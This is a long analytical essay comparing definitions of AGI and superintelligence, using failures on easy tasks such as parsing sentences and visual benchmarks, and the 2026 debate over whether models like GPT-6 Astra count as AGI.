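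A consistent parsing error violates this condition. A system that always takes the first noun in a sentence to be the one acting would read "The man was killed by the lion" and might give a probability of 0.9 that the man did the killing. Anyone who knows English can tell that this estimate is about 0.9 too high, and someone who reversed the system's answers to passive sentences would be right almost every time. The system is therefore not efficient about sentences, though it might still be efficient about hydrogen atoms.

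The system would fail the test even if its errors had no pattern. If it misread one sentence in ten at random, nobody could predict which ones, but a person who saw the sentence and the answer could spot the mistake immediately. People already know the right answer, as they don't with next year's share prices. Epistemic efficiency is therefore especially demanding for tasks that people find easy, since somebody can correct almost any mistake.

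The definition is stricter still because it compares the system with every person and every group. Many adults accept the sentence about Beijing, but a linguist can explain why it has no clear meaning, so a system that insisted it made sense would make an error that some human could predict.

Yudkowsky adds a similar condition for plans, which he calls instrumental efficiency. Suppose people think a superintelligence will follow plan $\pi_0$, but they can see that another plan, $\pi_1$, would serve its goals better:

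$$E[U \mid \pi_0] < E[U \mid \pi_1]$$

Here $U$ measures how well the outcome fits the system's goals. If people can see that $\pi_1$ would serve those goals better than $\pi_0$, they should expect a superintelligence not to follow $\pi_0$, though it may have an even better plan than $\pi_1$. Suppose a system keeps losing money because it misreads contracts. People can see that having another program read the contracts would be better. A superintelligence trying to make money would already be doing this, so if the losses continue, the system is probably not a superintelligence.

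*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a weaker standard for "superhuman AI". The AI must be clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still do better at a few tasks. The page reserves "superintelligence" for AI that people cannot compete with in any practically important domain. The wording of the weaker standard does not rule out a parsing gap, but the gap would be a strange exception even there, because nearly every adult would beat the machine, not only top humans.

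### Levels of AGI and degrees of generality

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced the scale of AI ability that runs from "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person or slightly better, through "competent" to "superhuman". The scale rates performance, which is how a system ranks among people on a task, separately from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given rank. A Competent AGI must perform at or above the median on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence must outperform every human across a wide range of tasks, and may also have abilities that no human has, such as communicating with animals.

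The comparison includes only adults who have the skill being tested. To judge a system's written English, for example, evaluators would compare it with people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction is reasonable for a specialised skill and makes no difference for a skill that every speaker has.

Ranking systems against people works badly for easy skills. On Dentella and colleagues' questions, a perfect system would have beaten the 349 people (87%) who made at least one mistake and tied with the other 51. Unless ties count in its favour, it would rate as "competent" but not "expert", which requires beating 90% of people, and no score could make it "superhuman". A system that answered 90% of the questions correctly might rank below most people, because a typical person gets about 96% right.

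Morris and colleagues leave the other axis less defined, without specifying which tasks count, how many a system must pass or whether any are compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent even though they can't do some things. Yet they also write that a tester can show that a system is not an AGI just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

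These two statements would conflict for a system whose only weakness was basic parsing. It could pass 99% of the tasks, but its one failure is the kind a tester would look for. The most natural way to reconcile the statements is to consider why Morris and colleagues don't require 100%. They think that after enough testing, any remaining failures will be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. Misunderstanding ordinary sentences is neither specialised nor unusual, so it should still disqualify a system.

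They also describe learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help as essential for generality. A system with both abilities could cope with a parsing gap, because it would either learn to parse or ask what a sentence meant. If a system kept confidently misreading sentences after people had corrected it, that would be evidence that it lacked one of these abilities, which matter more than parsing.

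*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, divides generality more finely, because simply calling a system narrow or general says too little about its likely impact. Their levels are:

- G.0: no ability to perform a task in any domain
- G.1: one task, such as a single game
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that use different cognitive abilities
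- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: every human cognitive task in every domain

A system that could not parse basic sentences might reach G.4 but could never reach G.5. The levels are still too coarse for Bostrom's definition, because a system that covers 51% of domains and one that covers 99% are both at G.4, but only the second would cover "virtually all" domains.

### Comparing a machine with a whole research field

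Genewein and colleagues also use the phrase "virtually all", but they compare the machine with a whole research field of experts, who get ten years and the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because experts who could use any technology could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and then no machine could ever beat them. A superintelligence must also finish at least about ten times faster than the experts.

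A bigger group of people raises the standard a lot for a problem like designing a drug, but barely changes it for understanding a simple sentence. Ten thousand linguists understand "The man killed the lion" no better than one child does, so a machine could beat them only on speed.

Genewein and colleagues consider another definition, based on whether people have become obsolete: a system would be superintelligent if it performed about as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They decided against this because it could set a much higher standard, and because it might suggest that people no longer matter, when it still takes people to get results that people find worthwhile. But this definition would be very good at revealing gaps in easy skills. A system that could not parse sentences would fail, because one ordinary adult could improve its performance by explaining them.

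### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think researchers should stop aiming for generality. In February 2026 they proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a better goal. An SAI can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks people cannot do. They measure an SAI by how quickly it learns new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, which is based on efficient learning, but they reject his use of human intelligence as the benchmark.

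Their case against generality starts with the argument that human intelligence is less general than it seems. People can do, or learn to do, nearly everything they think of as a task, but calling them general for that reason is circular, because it uses the range of human abilities to define generality. Evolution prepared people for the tasks on which their survival depended. People cannot match some other animals at echolocation, for example, and they rarely notice how much else they cannot do.

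Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that generality limits how well a system can do each task. According to the "no free lunch" theorem in mathematics, no learning method is best for every possible problem. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy across an unlimited number of tasks also has almost none for each. They therefore expect a system built to fold proteins to be better at it than one that must also fold laundry.

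Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people have limited time and memory, so they can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks.

That response is true, but it does not show that the word "general" is a mistake. A general hospital does not treat every disease, and most definitions of AGI use the word in a similarly limited way, to mean roughly the range of tasks that people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a misleading word matters when it names the goal of a whole field, which may be true but is an argument about the name.

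Their own definition also keeps most of what they object to, because a system that can learn to exceed people at *any* human task has at least as wide a range as an AGI. Elsewhere in the paper they narrow this to anything "important" that people can do, but they leave open how to decide what is important or useful.

The theorem gives them less support than it may seem to, because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. The problems people face have a lot in common, so practice on one often helps with another. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but point out that AIXI, the ideal general agent, must eventually overtake it as the set becomes broader. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so this is not evidence about any machine someone could build, but it does show that whether specialists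 win depends on how many different tasks there are.

An SAI would not need to know how to parse sentences, as long as it could learn to do so quickly. A system that could never learn to parse them would not qualify, since almost every adult can do it. The cases in between are unclear because Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify how fast a system has to learn. If one system needs an hour to learn English and another needs ten years, the first ranks higher on their metric, but the metric has no threshold for deciding whether either qualifies.

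### Coverage and effect

All these definitions are based on the range of tasks a system can do or learn. Other definitions are based on the system's effect on the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes "transformative AI", researcher Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The definition requires no particular skill, so a system that could not parse a sentence would qualify if it changed the world that much.

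Even in ordinary systems, generality and effect on the world can differ widely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on both generality and efficacy, their term for how much an agent can change its environment and how much that environment matters. An agent that acts in the physical world gets a higher efficacy rating than an equally capable one that can act only through people or inside a simulation.

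| System | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using software tools | 3 | 3 |

The car is less general than either chatbot, but it has a higher efficacy rating because it acts directly on the physical world, where its mistakes may be impossible to undo.

A definition based on effect has an obvious weakness as a definition of intelligence, because the effect of a system depends on much more than its abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years:

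$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4^{10}} \approx \$954$$

The effect on the world could be enormous, although the AI would be no more capable than before.

Adoption can also be slow. Sarma and colleagues report that electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts are out of date, and some of the 69-year difference probably comes from how the survey worded the questions, but it still shows how much can depend on the choice of definition. Morris and colleagues prefer to define AGI by what a system could do, partly because laws and public opinion can delay its use for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

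Despite these weaknesses, an AI's effects are a better guide to how dangerous it is. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion before it qualifies as AGI under any definition. Leading AI companies therefore tie their safety rules to specific dangerous abilities. Persuading people would usually require a good command of language, but a program that found weaknesses in other programs might do serious harm without understanding any English. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. These flaws could let users gain permissions they should not have. The AI also drafted fixes, but an attacker could use the same ability to find flaws and break in.

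Yudkowsky agrees that full superintelligence is rarely necessary for the problems that worry him, and the page accompanying his book with Soares calls it "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) takes a middle position, defining AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence because that combination would let machines replace people entirely. Under this definition, breadth of ability matters because it helps machines replace people. If a machine could not understand sentences, people would still have an advantage in work that requires understanding them, at least until the machine found another way to do that work.

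Chalmers argues that a machine whose results look superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it is "truly" intelligent. Similarly, a machine that could design a new pathogen but regularly misread "The man was killed by the lion" would not be a superintelligence by Yudkowsky's definition, but people would have just as much reason to fear the pathogen.

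## Do failures on easy tasks refute general intelligence? The 2026 dispute

Some researchers think AI has already achieved general intelligence, a lower standard than superintelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued this in a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too," Chen says in Johnson's account for the University of California. Critics replied that these models still make mistakes no adult would make, and that even their correct answers may not come from intelligence.

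### Judging machines as people judge each other

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. This requires breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and science) and depth (strong performance within them). They concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think clear cases are enough to make the definition usable. For example, people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

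Their main argument is about fairness. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes their point that nobody looks inside another person's head to check for understanding. People infer intelligence from what others say and do. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence adds up, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way. Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they use:

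- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- Expert level: olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

They judged that the best models had reached the first two levels. They don't require the third, which very few people reach.

They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, because experts make mistakes even in their own fields. In their view, it doesn't require every ability either, since an octopus can control eight arms independently and people can't. It doesn't require fast learning, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who needed one year. (Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, would disagree.) It also doesn't require a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking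 communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio.

Chen and colleagues likewise compare models' false statements to people's false memories. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single error disqualifies a machine, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of error are alike. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that a model "just picks the wrong statistic correlate", so it can make mistakes quite unlike a person's.

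### The right answers from the wrong process

Salvaggio (2026) says in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the commentary relies on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, uses an old example to argue that doing the tasks isn't enough for intelligence. The example is a giant look-up table that lists every possible typed conversation and a suitable reply to each. It would pass any typed test, including any test of parsing, but nobody would call it intelligent. The intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the replies.

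Such a table could never exist. There are about $27^{100}$, or $10^{143}$, ways to fill 100 characters with letters and spaces, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table would not fit in the visible universe but thinks this is irrelevant, because once people admit that an unintelligent system could give all the right answers, they can't rule out a smaller one that does the same.

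Maudlin is right about the definition. If general intelligence just means being able to do the tasks, the lookup table has it, and Legg and Hutter accepted that result for their own definition. The example is a weaker objection to the argument from evidence. A real system cannot store an answer to every question, so one that handles new questions well must be doing something else, which could be intelligence.

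Maudlin also argues that where behaviour comes from affects what it proves. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but they shouldn't trust a glance if they know people have worked hard to make imitation fruit. Similarly, a good essay is strong evidence of intelligence in a person writing without help, but weaker evidence in a program trained on billions of words by people. This makes odd failures more informative in machines than in people. A good writer who misreads a simple sentence is probably just tired, but a model that does so may be writing good essays without the understanding they seem to show.

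In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give an example of people and models reaching similar answers in different ways. The two often agreed on how trustworthy news sources were. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. The reply also describes AI's mathematical results as mainly fast recombination of known techniques. This claim has held up poorly, because in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

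Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), argues that statistical prediction of the next piece of text explains what a language model does without any appeal to intelligence. To establish AGI, it argues, researchers would have to find behaviour that this mechanism alone cannot explain. But no physical system could pass that test once scientists fully understood the system. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the whole brain. The mechanism is also too general to explain why one model can read the telescope sentence and another can't, and Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how models acquired their abilities.

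The philosopher Edward Feser doesn't think the failures are decisive either. *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026) compares AI to stage magic, whose methods can only ever imitate real magic. Failures may expose the trick, but fixing them only makes the trick more convincing. If Feser is right, no test of parsing could settle whether a machine is intelligent. But he usefully distinguishes intelligence from what follows from it. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Language follows from that ability but can be blocked by brain damage. This fits the case of S.A., who lost his grammar but could still reason.

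### Leaving out tasks that machines can't do

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, sees "something shifty" in how Chen and colleagues define intelligence. They define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but when critics say that some of those tasks involve movement, they accuse the critics of anthropocentric bias. Story says their own definition is anthropocentric. The alien on the radio might be intelligent, he says, but it wouldn't have AGI in their sense if it lacked abilities such as motor control.

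They could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" tasks allows exceptions. The first reply is awkward because Moravec showed how much processing it takes to see and pick up a block. The second is fair, but they would need a way to choose the exceptions, or anyone could exempt the tasks that a favourite machine does badly.

Suppose a model could prove theorems but not understand "The man killed the lion". Its defenders might correctly say that sentences are peculiar to humans, that octopuses manage without them, and that S.A. can reason without parsing. But if they had defined AGI by human tasks, they would be doing what Story objects to, because understanding sentences is one of the most ordinary human tasks. Chen and colleagues don't defend models this way. They list language among the domains that general intelligence covers, and their lowest level of evidence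 requires literacy and conversation.

A better way to choose exceptions is to ask what else depends on the missing ability. Hawking could still do physics when he was paralysed, but a chatbot that can't parse sentences can't follow the requests it receives. This test gives a good reason to treat movement and parsing differently, without favouring human abilities as such.

*Turing cycles*, a short reply to the commentary, criticizes the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. It argues that such intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

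### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a similar idea in detail. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But they deny that it can be reduced to a single score because, as Majumdar also argued, the result depends on the choice and weighting of tasks.

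Some comparisons still hold. If one system is at least as good as another at everything, and better at something, no sensible weighting will reverse their order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. But when each system does some things better, as with a person and a current language model, their ranking can depend on the weighting.

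Chilson and Schwitzgebel also question why people should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence "despite being bad at spelling". People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, and a creature with the opposite profile could just as well consider people odd. They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses familiar intelligence, and expect AI to have strange intelligence, which combines superhuman abilities with surprising errors. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant" systems, which surpass people in some areas and fall far below them in others. Such a system might never resemble a person at any stage of its development.

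Their main example comes from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. That inference would be reasonable if intelligence were a single scale, because a system that failed at an easy task could hardly be capable of harder ones. If intelligence has many dimensions, the error shows only that the program has a particular weakness. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence, even though their mistakes might look silly to a creature that the illusions don't affect.

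The argument also applies to successes. Language models can beat the average person on an IQ test, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel say this doesn't show that they have the other abilities that may go with a high score in people. For the same reason, a system's ability to prove theorems doesn't show that it can read a contract. Chen and colleagues avoid the crudest version of this mistake because they rely on many kinds of evidence. But olympiad problems, PhD-level questions and typed conversations have a lot in common, and success at all of them is weak evidence of how well a model understands a photograph.

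### When a failure is more than a blind spot

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject conclusions about general intelligence drawn from failure on "a single task or small range of tasks". They say much less about which failures should count against it. Without some criterion, any failure could be excused by calling the intelligence "strange". Feser imagines someone defending the intelligence of a stone by saying that intelligence needn't work as it does in people, which nobody would find convincing.

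Part of the answer follows from their definition of generality as the range of goals a system can achieve. Failures across many unrelated tasks directly reduce that range. A system that failed at parsing, counting and planning would be less general than one that failed only at parsing.

Their comparison with optical illusions suggests other ways to judge how serious a failure is. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inward and those on the other point outward. The illusion depends on a special drawing, it causes little trouble in daily life, and anyone who suspects a mistake can check with a ruler. A failure is more serious when it happens in ordinary situations, affects other tasks, or continues after the system has had a chance to check.

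By these tests, o3's approval of "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" is a lot like an optical illusion. Regularly confusing who killed whom would be a serious failure, and it would be even harder to excuse as a blind spot if the model kept doing it after a user explained the mistake.

Sensitivity to wording is another bad sign, because it casts doubt on a system's correct answers too. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell asks why language models answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with it in another. Rewording can also mislead people, but usually only when the new wording is confusing.

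### Easy tasks that still defeat the best models

Many well-known failures have disappeared. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about everyday situations, people averaged 83.7% and once outscored every model. According to Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 now scores 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. The human average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each, which leaves a margin of error of about five points, so it is safer to say that the models have caught up than that they are ahead. People no longer do much better than models on trick questions in text or on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

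Models still have trouble with pictures and videos. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions that people answer by intuition. Twenty people got 93.1% right, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. The table gives examples and scores for each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | What happens after someone switches a track by hand? | 97.0% | 58.2% |
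| Space and physics | Would this vehicle fit between two parked cars? | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social | Why does this person stop running after a bus? | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Abstract | What does the hidden label on a beaker say, given the labels around it? | 89.2% | 55.6% |

These questions favour people to some extent, because Guo and colleagues kept a question only if three reviewers all agreed on the answer, and they threw out about 85% of their original questions. But it is hard to see how else to write fair questions about intuition, and agreement among reviewers can't explain a gap of almost 40 points. The models also couldn't have reached their scores by guessing, since Astra got only 6.6% without the pictures and videos.

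Guo and colleagues then sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model had misperceived something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it was facing. In another 41%, it had failed to infer something that was not visible, such as a motive. Only 5% came from faulty logic. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of them did so for the same reason. That looks like a shared blind spot, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict, but a very large one that covers ordinary scenes rather than specially designed drawings.

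*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found large weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra again came first, but it scored only 65.6% even with three attempts at each task. It scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart but only 31.7% on grounding, which means connecting words to the right part of a picture.

Some of these figures may already be too low, because neither test included GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. On another set of easy visual tasks, in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), it scored 90.2%, compared with 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 62.4% on the same tasks, although it had scored nearly 98% on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

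### Does reliability belong to intelligence?

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, measures whether models get easy questions right every time. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four closely related questions. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

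The top five models got between 96% and 98% of the answers right on a single attempt. On the stricter measure, which requires consistent success across related prompts, they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues found that all five models could get at least one right answer in every group, so the problem was usually inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability. Of the wrong answers across the 18 models tested, 73% involved visual perception.

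These results are not as bad as they may seem. Kelly and colleagues chose the original prompts partly because at least one of five earlier models had failed them, so the test overrepresents weaknesses. Requiring four correct answers in a row also lowers anyone's score. Dentella and colleagues estimated that a typical person gets a simple question about who did what right 96% of the time. If each mistake is an independent accident, that person would get four such questions right with probability

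$$0.96^4 \approx 0.85.$$

That is about the same as the average for the five models, which shows that a score of 85% on such a strict measure is compatible with having the skill. It doesn't prove that the models are as reliable as people, because the questions are different.

The exam provides less evidence about language. *Humanity's First Exam* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 88.9% on reasoning and language, but this category also covers cause and effect and everyday physics. The category has so few prompts that the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere between 72% and 100%. The result therefore gives little reason to think that the best current models have trouble with ordinary sentences.

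Whether such lapses count against general intelligence depends partly on whether general intelligence requires reliability. Marcus thinks it does. In 2023 he defended a definition of AGI as flexible, general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" at least compare with a person's. He was objecting to Shane Legg's standard of doing better than typical people at virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Marcus argued that nobody would want a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic, because a calculator is supposed to be right every time.

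Marcus's calculator example shows that reliability makes a tool useful, but not that reliability is part of intelligence. Calculators are extremely reliable but not intelligent, and a brilliant mathematician may often make mistakes in arithmetic. Marcus's definition also sets a lower standard than his example, because it only requires reliability comparable to a person's, and people are bad at long multiplication. A machine could meet that standard and still occasionally get hard sums wrong. The standard is strictest on tasks that people find easy, so the machine must almost never misread "The man killed the lion", because people almost never do.

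A better reason to include reliability is that long tasks consist of many easy steps. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes, its chance of getting through 50 steps without an error is

$$0.97^{50} \approx 0.22.$$

A system like this could do each part of a job and still usually fail at the whole job. If general intelligence includes carrying out ordinary projects, a generally intelligent system must either make very few errors or have a way of catching them.

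People mostly rely on catching their misreadings. They reread a confusing sentence, ask what someone meant or admit that they aren't sure. In Guo and colleagues' study, people said they were unsure about 63 of the 522 questions. They got 85.7% of those right, compared with 94.1% of the rest, so their doubts were somewhat informative. Marcus similarly wants an AGI to recognize which tasks it can't do and decline them. Two models can get the same score on a parsing test, but one that detects when it may have misread a sentence can request clarification, while one that is always confident will act on its mistakes.

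## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI may have arrived with it. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Neither named a test that Astra had passed. Other people have proposed many tests for AGI, and their results differ.

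### Two claims without a test

Brockman hedged by calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term was now more of a spiritual concept connected with the company's mission, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call GPT-6 an AGI. The essay adds that three OpenAI executives gave different accounts of progress. One said AGI would come by the end of the year, and another put progress at 80%.

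Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman also said AGI had come in bits and pieces, rather than in one big moment as he had once predicted. That fits how unevenly AI has improved. But if AGI comes in pieces, deciding whether it has arrived requires a standard for how many pieces are enough.

In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Huang's announcement mentioned that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). TechSpot reports that his evidence in March was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and suspects that both announcements were meant to sell chips. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make Huang wrong, but his two claims are hard to reconcile, which is a bigger problem. If AGI existed in March, Astra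 can't be what brought it.

### Astra against the proposed tests

On 10 September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950. AGI Society runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject. The table lists some of these tests and other results AGI Society reports.

| Test | What it asks of a system | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra |
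|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing test) | Converse as a person would | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for | From earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
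| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert academic questions | 57.2% |

Astra clearly did well in mathematics and on the games, and less well on the academic questions. Most of these tests have no pass mark for AGI, so the results are hard to sort into passes and failures.

AGI Society also lists proposals that would be much harder to run, such as the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The scores in the table all come from tests done on a computer, so they can't show how well a robot controlled by Astra would perform. None of these tests measures sentence parsing by itself. The Turing test would come closest, since a system that kept confusing who did what to whom would soon be recognized as a machine.

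The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI. That seems right, but a group of tests could still show whether a system meets a particular definition.

Broad comparisons with other models raise another doubt. On the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored 61, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a different index that put Astra first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162. The three models were close on both indexes. Anyone who thinks Astra's overall ability made it an AGI should probably say the same of Fable 5.1, and needs a good reason to exclude Sol.

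### If mastering language is enough

On one view, AGI came years before any of these models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it leads to a much broader range of abilities. Predicting the next word of a text requires knowing grammar and a good deal about the world, and once a model understands requests, people can ask it for almost anything.

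Agüera y Arcas accepts that language and reasoning can be separated in people, as they were in S.A., but says that they are not cleanly separated in language models. In his view, parsing matters more for a language model than for a person because the model's other abilities grew out of learning language.

The argument explains why chatbots are so versatile, but "complete" is too strong. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing but none for storing long-term memories. Language let people ask GPT-5 to remember something the following week, but it didn't give GPT-5 the ability to do so. Agüera y Arcas can reply that generality and skill are separate, so the early models were general but not very good. On that view, Astra made AI more skilled, and Brockman dated the start of the "AGI era" several years too late.

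Two veterans of AGI research are harder to satisfy. Joscha Bach tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn better than people after reading far less. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do, but faster. Goertzel is an expert, though, and most definitions of AGI require far less than matching an expert at his own work.

### Ten tasks, eight needed

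Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He pointed to a test he had agreed on in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes ten tasks and the two men's bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Both agree that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

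According to Marcus and Brundage, four of the tasks might be expected of ordinary adults, two take an expert, and four push the limits of the most proficient people. They don't say which tasks belong to which group, but their list seems to follow that order. The last column shows whether a task is easy, meaning it needs no special training or noticeable effort.

| Task | Apparent level | Easy for most adults? |
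|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| Answer similar questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | Mostly |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | No |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Ordinary adult | Partly |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | No |
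| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Expert | No |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Best people | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best people | No |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Best people | No |
| Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check | Best people | No |

The obituaries look out of place among the ordinary tasks because Marcus and Brundage later required them to be of New York Times quality. The bet leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

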